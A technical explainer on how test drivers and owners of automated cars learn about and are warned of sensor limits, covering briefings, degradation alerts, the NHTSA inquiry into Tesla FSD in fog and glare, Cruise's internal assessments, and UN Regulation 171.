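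Someone outside the development team can also choose a few targets that the developers have not seen before the test. A miss on these is more informative than a miss on a familiar tyre, because the developers cannot have tuned the software to them. Once the developers have seen a target, it moves to the ordinary list and the outsider picks another.

The obstacles found by either method depend on where people look. For example, a highway crew's log would list plenty of tyres and timber but no chains across driveways.

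## Telling operators about known limits before they drive

A test result such as "misses black tyres on unlit roads" protects people only if the operator learns of it before the drive, because the car gives no warning when it misses something. Companies can pass on such results in five ways.

| Channel | Who writes it | Who reads it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual | the carmaker | the owner, perhaps once | long lists without distances or rates |
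| Test-driver training | the company that tests the car | test drivers | drivers forget; the car changes after the course |
| Release notes for a software version | the developers | owners and test crews | they describe improvements and omit new misses |
| Daily briefing | test managers | the crew about to drive | the list grows too long, and crews stop listening |
| Limits on place, time, weather and speed | safety engineers, mostly in software and maps | staff who send out the cars | they cover only conditions that someone can foresee or the car can recognise |

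### What owner's manuals leave out

Volvo warns owners that low trailers can be "difficult for the radar unit to detect, or are not detected at all". It advises them to be particularly careful behind one when using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Volvo does not explain in the warning how a crash could happen. The radar may detect the lorry but not the trailer behind it, so the car keeps its distance from the lorry. If the car is set to stop 4 metres behind the lorry and the trailer is 6 metres long, the car hits the trailer before it stops.

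Polestar's *Radar sensor limitations* warns that the radar detects a vehicle ahead much less well if its speed "differs greatly" from the driver's own. Polestar does not put a number on "greatly", and owners have to work out for themselves that the extreme case is a stopped car on a motorway, the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Polestar also warns that the radar may detect a vehicle late or not at all because its field of view is limited.

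Toyota is blunter in a Prius manual, writing that the sensor "cannot detect plastic obstacles such as traffic cones". It adds that the sensor may occasionally miss pedestrians, animals, bicycles, motorcycles, trees and snowdrifts. The manual doesn't give the frequency, so an owner can't tell whether the sensor misses a pedestrian one time in five or one in a thousand.

None of these three warnings gives a distance or a rate. Only Volvo adds advice, but its phrase "particularly careful" could mean leaving a longer gap, covering the brake or switching the function off. The vagueness is understandable, because one manual has to serve for years in every climate, and a distance that is right for a lorry is wrong for a motorcycle. A carmaker may also fear that owners will read a figure as a promise.

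An owner could not do much with a miss rate while driving. A clear instruction is more useful and needs no figures: "If the lorry ahead is towing a low trailer, switch off adaptive cruise control, because the car may follow the lorry and hit the trailer."

### What the guidance for test drivers asks

Test drivers should learn far more about a car's known limits than owners do, at least where their employer follows the industry's voluntary guidance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme attached to SAE, published *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), which covers people who supervise Level 4 and Level 5 prototypes from inside the car.

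It recommends that companies choose people who expect the car to fail. Training starts in the classroom, where trainees learn which sensors the car has, what each contributes to detecting objects, and where each is strong or weak. They also learn the limits of the car's control and behaviour. The aim is for drivers to adjust their trust as conditions change, for example by relying less on the camera when they turn into low sun.

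Trainees then move to a closed course, where they first ride through scripted scenes in which the instructors know how the car will react. Next, the instructors introduce situations that the car cannot handle, so that the trainee has to intervene, and let the car drive in a degraded state. The consortium calls this fault-injection training and rules it out on public roads. Trainees also practise swerving round potholes and objects that appear suddenly. They must pass a written test and a closed-course test before they supervise a car in traffic, at first alongside experienced staff. Later re-evaluations include a written test on the car's current hardware and software.

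The low obstacles used in track tests suit this training well. An instructor can show trainees the car stopping for a tyre by day and failing to detect the same tyre at night, and mark a line where they have to steer away. The consortium does not prescribe this exercise, a minimum number of training hours or a pass mark, so two companies can follow its guidance and prepare their drivers very differently.

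SAE International has since included much of this content in its recommended practice J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), which covers prototypes from Level 3 to Level 5. SAE also wants managers to explain to testers any hardware or software update that affects the car's performance, and to pair novices with experienced testers. According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, the first edition, from 2015, largely ignored backup drivers. Backup drivers came under closer scrutiny after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its driver was watching a programme on a phone.

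Neither document covers remote driving or owners who supervise a Level 2 car. A teleoperator may therefore get none of this training before driving the same prototype that test drivers use, unless the company decides to provide it.

### Updates, briefings and operating limits

Training covers the car as it was on the day of the course, but a later software update can create a new blind spot. For example, the software might delete lidar points less than 15 centimetres above the ground as road surface, and engineers might raise that limit to 25 centimetres. The car then brakes for fewer bumps, and the engineers describe the change in the release note as "fewer unnecessary slowdowns". A crew that reads only the note will not know that the software now also deletes the points from a tyre 20 centimetres high.

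To prevent this, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium asks the test company to list every significant change, its effect on how the car works, and the car's known limitations. New software should also pass regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. For low obstacles, this means driving at the same tyre, beam and post again with every version that changes detection, filtering or fusion. Replaying saved sensor data can catch some problems with less effort.

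Test managers should go through updates and known limitations with the crew at least once a day, and before every trip if the software or the assignments change that often. The briefing also covers the route, road conditions and the weather forecast. After a trip, new limitations go onto the list for the following shifts.

A list of known limits that only grows will eventually be too long to be useful. Going through forty entries at half a minute each takes 20 minutes, and by the end few people will remember the first ones. The briefing already covers route and weather, so managers can pick out the entries that apply that day. A crew driving at noon does not need the entry about unlit roads. If the trip runs into the evening, the crew needs a new briefing, and the consortium asks companies to repeat the pre-trip steps after any change to the crew, the vehicle or the trip.

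Limits on where, when and how fast the car may run are safer than any briefing because they do not depend on the crew's memory. A speed cap in the software, such as the 64 km/h calculated earlier for a timber beam, protects even a crew that has forgotten the reason for it. These limits are weaker against hazards that nobody can map in advance, such as a single tyre on an otherwise clear road.

### What Cruise knew about children and holes

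When no one sits in the car, only remote staff can be briefed, so the company has to rely mostly on the car's operating limits. Internal Cruise documents show how much can then depend on a company's own judgement. The Intercept, an investigative news site, published their contents in early November 2023. By then, Cruise had suspended its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

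SFist (2023), a San Francisco news site, quoted an assessment that "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children." Cruise wrote that it still needed to be able to tell children from adults. In one test drive, a Cruise car detected a toddler-sized dummy but hit it with a side mirror at 45 km/h.

Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* quotes the documents' explanation. Cruise's cars had encountered few children, so the company had "very few events to estimate risk from", and it lacked software that could recognise children precisely. To compensate, human workers behind the scenes identified children the software could not.

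Cruise also knew that its cars could not reliably detect large holes, including construction pits with people inside. The Intercept reviewed a video in which a car nearly drove into such a pit while the workers inside frantically tried to stop it. SFist reports that Cruise estimated its fleet, at its size then, would drive into a hole once every several years. More cars would mean more such incidents. If "several" means five years for the 950 cars that Cruise recalled that month, a fleet of 10,000 would drive into a hole about twice a year.

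Cruise replied that its software had not failed to detect children but had "merely failed to classify them as children", whom the software treats as more likely to move unpredictably. Detection and classification are separate steps, and the test with the dummy fits Cruise's account. But a car that mistakes a child for a small adult may still leave too little room for a sudden dash. Cruise also said that its cars had beaten a human benchmark in simulated and closed-course tests of collisions with children, and that it had the lowest tolerance for the risk of hitting a child. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, called it "deeply irresponsible" to authorise driverless operation under these conditions while publicly presenting the cars as reasonably safe.

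The recall that followed a day after the report concerned what the cars do after a collision, and not children or holes.

The documents show that some people at Cruise knew of both limits, and that the company had its remote workers help recognise children. Neither SFist nor Jalopnik reports whether Cruise told those workers how often the software failed, or whether its test drivers received the assessments. Knowing about the problem with pits would hardly have helped remote staff, because they could not steer away from a hole that the car had not reported. The road workers had the best view of the danger but could only signal to the car by waving.

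### Experiments on prior information

A company might not disclose a car's limits for fear that customers will lose confidence in it. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested whether that fear is justified. They gave three groups of 17 drivers different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control system. One description was correct, one left out the problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

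Trust grew steadily among the drivers who had read the correct description. It also grew among those who had read about imaginary problems, though it started lower. Among the drivers who had read the idealised version, trust fell with each drive and did not recover. Warning drivers about problems therefore reduced their trust only a little, even when some of the problems were imaginary, while leaving out real problems reduced it a lot as soon as they appeared.

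The drivers also had a visual task to do at the wheel. The researchers recorded how often they completed it, reasoning that drivers do less of such a task when they expect a critical situation. Correctly informed drivers did less of it whenever a situation arose that the system might not handle. Those who had read the idealised version did so only after they had met the problem once. That first encounter was harmless with adaptive cruise control in a simulator, but on a road with a tyre in the lane it may end in a crash.

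Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, adds a study on real roads. Fifteen drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel. But in both studies, drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered while driving. This is a concern with low obstacles, which are rare. If a test driver meets a tyre in the lane once in a hundred shifts, the chance of not meeting one in the first 20 is 82 per cent. The thesis recommends reminding drivers of the limits periodically, for example on the car's display.

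How a limit is described also affects how well drivers respond to it. In *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2020) tested two descriptions of the same limit on 96 people in a simulator. One group learned how the system works, for example that it "cannot recognize static objects on the road". Another learned what the scene looks like, such as objects on the road closing a highway lane. The drivers who knew the scene intervened safely in 95 per cent of cases and took 2.0 seconds on average to intervene, against 88 per cent and 2.3 seconds for the others. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 8 metres in those 0.3 seconds.

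This is probably because drivers see the objects on the road, not how the sensors work. A driver who has learned that the car ignores static objects must first recognise that a mattress is one. Engineers still need the functional description because it covers objects that nobody has listed. The same experiment also varied whether people learned that the system might give no alert. Those who were explicitly warned of this, but only in functional terms, still tended to rely too much on the system.

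Experiments on a Swedish test track show that even a good explanation of a car's limits can fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had Volvo employees supervise a car that followed another vehicle flawlessly for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a balloon car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds away. In the two experiments where the test car did not brake by itself, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object, although they were looking at it.

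Sixteen of these drivers had read only a two-page manual, and five of them (31 per cent) crashed. The other 60 had attended half an hour of classroom training, most of them between a day and two weeks earlier. They had learned that the car does not detect objects on the road and had watched a video of such a case. Sixteen of the 60 (27 per cent) crashed, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two groups. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Several of those who crashed explained that they had expected the car to act because it had driven without error until then.

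The training may still have helped. No group went without instructions in a car that would not brake, so nobody knows how many untrained drivers would have crashed. The participants knew that they were on a test track, and some thought that hitting the object would probably do no harm. But the experiment shows that 30 minutes of faultless driving can override a clear warning, and a modern prototype may drive without error for weeks.

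Direct experience of the car's limits seems to last better. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people drive a simulated commute five times. For 22 of them, the system handled everything. The other 23 met five announced limits on every drive, such as heavy rain or a left turn, where the car asked them to take over and switched off 4 seconds later. Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without warning in both groups. It ignored a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barricade, nearly 6 seconds away at the posted 30 km/h.

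| Last drive | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

The drivers who had met limits reacted sooner and trusted the system less (3.2 points against 3.5). There were too few collisions to compare, and the two groups came from separate studies several months apart, so other differences may have contributed. Most participants were young men. Still, the second group had not practised on the barricade, so their earlier reactions suggest that experience with some limits makes drivers more watchful for others.

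Together, the experiments support the consortium's recommendation to train drivers in the classroom first and then on a closed course. A company that stops after the classroom gives its drivers only the training that proved inadequate in the Swedish experiment. Drivers also need to return to the closed course regularly, because they forget limits they do not encounter.

### A model briefing entry

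The entry below covers a tyre at night. It uses the invented night-time detection distances from the earlier example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | Tyre or other black object up to 20 cm high, lying in your lane |
| Conditions | Unlit road at night, dry, low beams on |
| Range | Lidar detects it from 85 m, camera from 45 m, radar from 25 m |
| Evidence | 30 track runs without a miss at 40 mph; the car could still miss up to one tyre in ten |
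| Speed cap | 40 mph (64 km/h) on unlit roads |
| What the car should do | Start slowing about 65 m before the object. If it misses the object, it will give no warning |
| What you should do | If you can see the object and the car is not already slowing, brake hard at once. Steer round it only if the next lane is empty |
| Not tested | Wet roads: drive manually |
| Valid for | This software version and this set of sensors only |

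The speed cap depends on how far the driver can see as well as how far the lidar can. With detection at 85 metres, a 1-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car could stop from 55 mph (88 km/h). But suppose that a driver with low beams recognises a black tyre at 50 metres, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 55 mph, the driver needs 75 metres to stop and hits the tyre. From 40 mph, the driver needs 47 metres and stops in time. A team should measure the recognition distance with its own drivers on its own roads, because the whole entry depends on it.

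The cap also simplifies the driver's decision. At 40 mph, a car that has detected the tyre is already slowing by the time the driver can see it. If the car is not slowing, it has missed the tyre, and the driver has no reason to wait for it to react, as many drivers on the Swedish track did. At 55 mph, the car would start to slow only about 60 metres from the tyre, leaving the driver less than half a second to notice.

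Some test drivers may hesitate to brake because they want to give the engineers a clean result. The briefing should explain that taking over early loses little information, because the engineers can replay the sensor data and check whether the car had detected the tyre.

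## Warning the operator during the drive

A driver who learned at the morning briefing that the camera works poorly in low sun still has to notice when this matters. Some cars check their own sensors and alert a human when glare, fog or dirt impairs them, which engineers call degradation detection. It can detect that the sun has blinded a camera, but it gives no alert when a clean camera misses a tyre in the road on a clear night.

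### How a car detects an impaired sensor

The simplest way to detect a blocked camera lens is to look for parts of the image that do not change. While the car moves, the road and the traffic shift from frame to frame, but a lump of mud on the lens covers the same pixels. An unlit field at night hardly changes either, so this check can cause false alarms in the dark. The software can also measure sharpness, because a water drop blurs the edges behind it, or compare the suspect patch with the overlapping picture from a neighbouring camera.

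Carmakers warn drivers about blocked sensors in different ways. The 2025 Nissan Leaf shows a yellow indicator and a "Camera Blocked" message, and its traffic-sign recognition turns off until the view clears. Polestar shows a "Sensor blocked" message and lists possible causes and suggested actions in the manual. For thick fog or heavy rain, the suggested action is "No action", which is correct as advice on cleaning, but a driver in fog still needs to slow down. Tesla warns that self-driving features "may not be available" when a camera is blocked or blinded, and lets the owner view a summary of poor camera visibility after the drive. A test team can compare that summary with its own notes on where the sun was low.

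Fog leaves the lens clean, so the software has to estimate how far the camera can see. In fog with visibility *V*, an object at distance *R* keeps a share exp(−3*R*/*V*) of its contrast. If lane markings have a contrast of 60 per cent close to the car and 10 per cent at 60 metres, then

*V* = 3 × 60 / ln(0.60/0.10) ≈ 100 metres

A visibility of 100 metres is less than the 113 metres a car needs to stop from 65 mph (105 km/h), so the software can warn the driver, or slow the car, before an obstacle appears. Even 100 metres overstates how far the camera can see most objects, because the figure refers to a black object against a bright sky. A tyre with a contrast of 20 per cent against the asphalt fades to 5 per cent at only 46 metres.

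The software can measure glare directly from the darkest pixels in an image. Almost every daytime scene contains something nearly black, such as the shadow under a car. If low sun adds 90 units of brightness across the image, as in the earlier example, even the darkest pixels have a value of at least 90.

A car with several kinds of sensor can also count how often they disagree. Suppose that the camera normally confirms 95 per cent of the vehicles that the lidar detects within 80 metres. If it confirms only four of the last ten, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a result that low about three times in a million. This check works only when there is other traffic to detect. A car with only cameras can compare them with one another, but fog affects them all.

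The easiest signal to obtain is the confidence score, between 0 and 1, that detection software gives each object. A general drop in these scores suggests that something is wrong with the image. However, the software can give high scores to wrong detections in an unfamiliar scene, so a high score is weaker evidence of a good view than a low score is of a bad one.

### Why an unseen object triggers no alert

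Each of these checks relies on a reference, such as the previous frame, a lane marking or a second sensor. If the car has never detected a tyre lying on the road, the checks have no reference for it. The lane markings are sharp, the other cars have high scores, and the patch of road under the tyre may also get a high score as empty asphalt.

The car cannot solve this problem by warning the operator whenever it might have missed something. Suppose that one kilometre in 10,000 has a tyre in the lane and that the system misses 60 per cent of tyres at night. After a kilometre at night without a detection, the probability that the car has just missed a tyre is about 1 in 17,000, so almost every such warning would be false.

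The car can recognise conditions that make misses likely, such as an unlit road. But a warning that stays on for a whole night drive adds little to the briefing and the speed cap.

A vehicle ahead of the car is an intermediate case. If the software has tracked a lorry for a minute and the lorry vanishes without turning off, the software can treat the loss as a symptom of a blind spot. If fog hid the lorry from the start, the software has no loss to detect, and only a visibility estimate can help.

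### The US investigation of Tesla's FSD

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system. Despite the name, the version that owners use is a Level 2 system. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

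At first the agency examined whether the system could perform in conditions such as fog, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) describes the matter the same way three weeks later. The allegation had narrowed by 18 March 2026, when the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. The alleged defect was now that the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. Investigators can therefore ask whether the car should have detected that its camera could not see through fog, without having to argue that the camera should have been able to.

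NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

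Tesla began removing radar and relying on cameras alone in May 2021. NHTSA found that the company developed the degradation detection system as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Fog and dust hardly weaken radar waves, and car radar is best at detecting moving vehicles ahead. A car with radar could therefore have kept track of such a vehicle and noticed that its camera had lost it. Radar would have helped less with a stationary vehicle, which radar software may filter out.

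Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the agency seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the system the next day. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them. Tesla does not expect the update to have made a difference in the other six. When the agency upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

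There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents. The crash rate in fog or glare is unknown because nobody has published how far these cars drove in those conditions.

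### The July 2026 letter and "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due on 12 August. The fourth concerns "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency asked for the emails and meeting notes about the document, the test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design change.

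The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* calls it almost certain that the document contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss. This is a guess from the title, which could also fit a note on a single incident, but the agency's description makes the guess reasonable. Electrek's editor adds that Elon Musk had conceded to him in private messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Musk argued for removing radar on the grounds that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar added more noise than information.

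The seventh request is more useful to anyone who designs a test. The agency asked Tesla to break the warning into steps and give the time for each:

- from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until an alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and whether the car brakes or steers before it disengages. A test team can log the same times on a closed track by driving towards a bank of artificial fog or a bright lamp. If recognition takes 1.5 seconds, the alert 1 second and the driver's response 1.5 seconds, a car at 65 mph travels 116 metres before the driver touches the brake.

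The agency also wants to know why Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether any studies measured the effect on drivers. It asks for counts of correct and false detections, the thresholds, and any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

Tesla has promoted a camera improvement called direct photon counting, which it said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the light each pixel collects instead of a processed picture. Glare would still add noise. In the earlier example, the road has a brightness of 10 units, the tyre differs from it by 2, and glare adds 90. If one unit is 100 photons per pixel, the tyre differs from the road by 200 photons. Photon counts fluctuate by about their square root, which is 32 without the glare and 100 with it,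 so the tyre's signal falls from about six times the noise to twice the noise. Averaging over many pixels recovers much of that loss if the sensor has not saturated, so the method could help a great deal without eliminating the problem. The agency asked Tesla for its tests.

### Tesla's answer so far

Tesla publicly maintains that the driver is responsible. According to Newsday, the company has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly warns drivers that the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. In a February 2026 filing to California regulators published by Electrek, Tesla claimed that a driver is seven times less likely to be in an accident with FSD engaged.

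Even if the second claim is accurate, a system can be much safer than average on clear days and still fail to warn its driver in fog. The first claim is stronger, since a supervising owner can see fog as well as the car can. But in glare, a driver with sunglasses and a lowered sun visor may see the road well and not know that the camera behind the windscreen cannot. Drivers can also see a hazard and fail to respond, as the crashes on the Swedish test track showed.

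The agency also doubts that Tesla's message is consistent. In its letter, it suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for intervening. It quotes 15 public statements, including Tesla's post that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether each overstates what the system can do. A separate investigation into traffic violations with FSD engaged, described in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), also covers whether the car warns its driver adequately.

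Outsiders cannot check most of Tesla's technical answers. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked answers secret permanently, arguing that they would help competitors and that others could use them to "smear Tesla's brand". Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response to a follow-up in summer 2025, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

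On 6 August 2026, the agency gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of the answers, including the one on "Radar Saves Us". The answers on warning intervals and on the yellow alert were still due on 12 August, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In September, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* on two deaths in US crashes of another kind, in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports, so it is unclear whether a false alarm caused them.

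### How much warning a driver needs

An alert "immediately before" a crash may come too late to prevent it. At 65 mph, a car covers 58 metres in 2 seconds, and a driver who takes 1 second to react travels half of that distance before braking. If the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared over the remaining 29 metres, it still hits the obstacle at about 47 mph (75 km/h), with just over half of its original kinetic energy.

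For a warning *T* seconds before impact, a reaction time *t* and braking at *a*, the impact speed is

*u* = √(*v*² − 2*a* · *v* · (*T* − *t*))

as long as the driver reacts before the impact and the expression under the root is positive. If it is zero or negative, the car stops in time. The reaction time matters as much as the warning time, because each second of either is worth 29 metres at this speed.

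| Warning before impact at 65 mph | Driver reacts in 1 s | Driver reacts in 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 65 mph | 65 mph |
| 2 s | 47 mph | 65 mph |
| 3 s | 12 mph | 57 mph |
| 4 s | stops | 34 mph |
| 5 s | stops | stops |

An attentive driver needs 3.1 seconds of warning and a slow one 4.6 seconds. A driver who first has to look up and find the obstacle is more likely to need the slow driver's 4.6 seconds. In fog, the driver may not see the obstacle yet when the alert sounds, and then has to brake based on the alert alone. This is another reason to link the alert to visibility and speed, which the car can assess continuously, rather than to the appearance of an obstacle.

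The crash of a Xiaomi SU7 in China shows how little a late alert can achieve even when the driver responds. On the night of 29 March 2025, the car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province with its highway assistance steering. Roadworks had closed its lane and diverted traffic to the other side. Three university students died. Xiaomi published a timeline three days later:

| Time | Event, according to Xiaomi |
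|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance active, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alert about mild driver distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Alert that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Alert about an obstacle ahead; the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal to 31 per cent |
| 22:44:26 | Brake pedal at 38 per cent |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits a concrete barrier |

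The last speed that Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h. The driver thus had roughly 2 to 4 seconds of warning. By the formula above, a driver who reacts in 1 second needs 3.3 seconds of warning to stop from 116 km/h. With 2 seconds, the same driver hits the barrier at 87 km/h even when braking hard. The timeline comes from the carmaker and uses whole seconds, so it cannot show whether a perfect response would have avoided the crash. According to the timeline, the driver took over within about a second of the alert, but too late to prevent the crash.

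This car had detected the obstacle, unlike most of the Teslas in the US investigation. Its version of the SU7 had cameras and radar but no lidar, and Xiaomi said that the car's automatic emergency braking did not respond to objects such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. The two earlier alerts were about the driver's attention, not the roadworks.

### Showing the driver what the car detects

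Some cars display the vehicles, people and lane markings that their software has detected. In principle, this lets a driver notice that the software has missed something in time to act. For example, a driver who sees a lorry ahead but an empty lane on the screen knows to brake. For each crash in its investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla to recreate what the screen would have shown just before and during the crash, which could reveal whether the driver had such a clue.

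In practice, a driver cannot continuously compare the screen with the road. At 65 mph, the car travels 29 metres during a one-second look at the screen, and a driver who has already noticed a tyre in the lane gains nothing by checking whether the car has detected it. The display can also mislead. If it has no symbol for a tyre, an empty lane on the screen may mean that the car has missed the tyre or only that it cannot draw one. The display is better suited to a test car with a crew of two, because one person can watch the road while the other watches the screen and calls out differences. Owners who use Tesla's Smart Summon to move an empty car watch a similar view on a phone.

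Other researchers have tried showing how sure the car is instead of what it detects. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. Drivers who saw a continuous display of the car's ability to drive itself took control faster when they had to, trusted the system less, and spent more time looking away from the road than drivers without the display.

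In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain, using drivers who were busy with other tasks. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a larger margin before a collision. They also rated the system as more trustworthy. In *Automation transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) showed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number. Drivers who saw it also took over more safely, but the display increased their workload.

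These results support warning drivers early about fog, snow or glare. But they come from simulators in which the display was a useful guide to the danger, and it is not a useful guide when the car misses an obstacle without registering any uncertainty. Drivers in the Swedish snow study looked away more when they had the display, which is sensible if the car is right about its own limits. If the car missed a tyre in the lane on an unlit road, the display would show high confidence, and a driver relying on it would be looking elsewhere. A company that adds an uncertainty display should therefore test it with obstacles the car does not detect, as well as in bad weather.

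### Alarm fatigue

A degradation detector faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as the sensors it checks. Suppose that glare or dirt seriously impairs the cameras in one minute of every 500, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of these minutes but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In 500 minutes it gives an average of 0.9 correct alerts and about 5 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alerts are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent without missing more impaired minutes would raise that share to about 64 per cent.

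In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students alarms during a demanding task. About nine in ten responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. Drivers have more at stake than students in a laboratory, but a driver who has seen a dozen harmless camera messages has good reason not to look at the next one right away.

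Camera messages seem to be frequent in Teslas. Tessie, an app for Tesla owners, publishes how often the cars report each alert. Tessie's *APP_w304_lssCamBlockedStatus* rates "Camera blocked or blinded" as common, with an incidence of 4.22 per cent, while Tessie's *APP_w334_frontCameraOccluded* lists an incidence below 0.01 per cent for a persistently blocked front camera. The first alert affects lane-keeping functions and the second the forward cameras that Autopilot needs, but an owner may treat them alike because both are about cameras. In 2024, Tesla changed its dirty-camera message to show which camera has the problem. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla significantly improves dirty camera alerts in 2024.33.5* calls the new version "less annoying".

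Tesla may also have made the "FSD Degraded" alert yellow and silent to annoy drivers less, though the company has not said so publicly. A silent icon may be enough for light haze, but a driver who is watching the road, as Tesla requires, can miss it because nothing draws attention to it. A better way to reduce false alarms is to chime only when the impairment is serious at the current speed, for example when estimated visibility falls below the stopping distance. Waiting to see whether an impairment lasts also filters out brief ones, but at 65 mph the car travels 87 metres during a 3-second wait.

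The car can also slow down by itself as visibility falls. This gives the driver more time even if the alert goes unnoticed, and the driver can feel it without looking at a screen. A false detection would slow the car unnecessarily, but US regulators recently judged a similar problem mild. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking because the demonstrated hazard was low, on the same day it sent Tesla the letter about missing warnings.

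### What UN Regulation 171 requires

Outside the United States, UN Regulation 171 covers part of this. It took effect in September 2024 and applies to Level 2 systems ("driver control assistance systems" in the regulation) in the European Union, Japan and other places that use UN vehicle rules. Under the regulation, the driver remains responsible throughout.

The car has to show whether the system is active, on standby or off. When the system detects that it has reached one of its limits or has a fault, it must notify the driver and hand back control in a way the driver can manage. It must also monitor the driver. After at most 5 seconds of looking away from the road, the driver gets a request to look back, and the warnings become more insistent if there is no response. At 65 mph, the car travels 145 metres in 5 seconds, which is more than the whole stopping distance.

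Before the drive, the carmaker must give owners free and accessible information about what the system can do, what its limits are and what the driver must still do. It may not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about its abilities. Several statements that NHTSA raised with Tesla would be hard to defend under that rule.

The duty to warn about limits depends on the system detecting them. A car that recognises fog and does not warn the driver would break the rule. If a car drives into fog without recognising it, compliance depends on what the maker told the approval authority about the system's limits and how the car detects them. An approval authority can therefore ask, as NHTSA did in its seventh request, which conditions the system cannot recognise. The system will not alert the driver to a black tyre on an unlit road, and the rule leaves the driver to spot it.

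## Catching a miss that the car does not report

When a car misses a tyre in its lane and gives no alert, the driver has to see the tyre, notice that the car is not slowing, and decide to brake while there is still room to stop. Good eyesight helps only with the first step. On the Swedish test track, more than a quarter of the drivers looked at the obstacle and still hit it.

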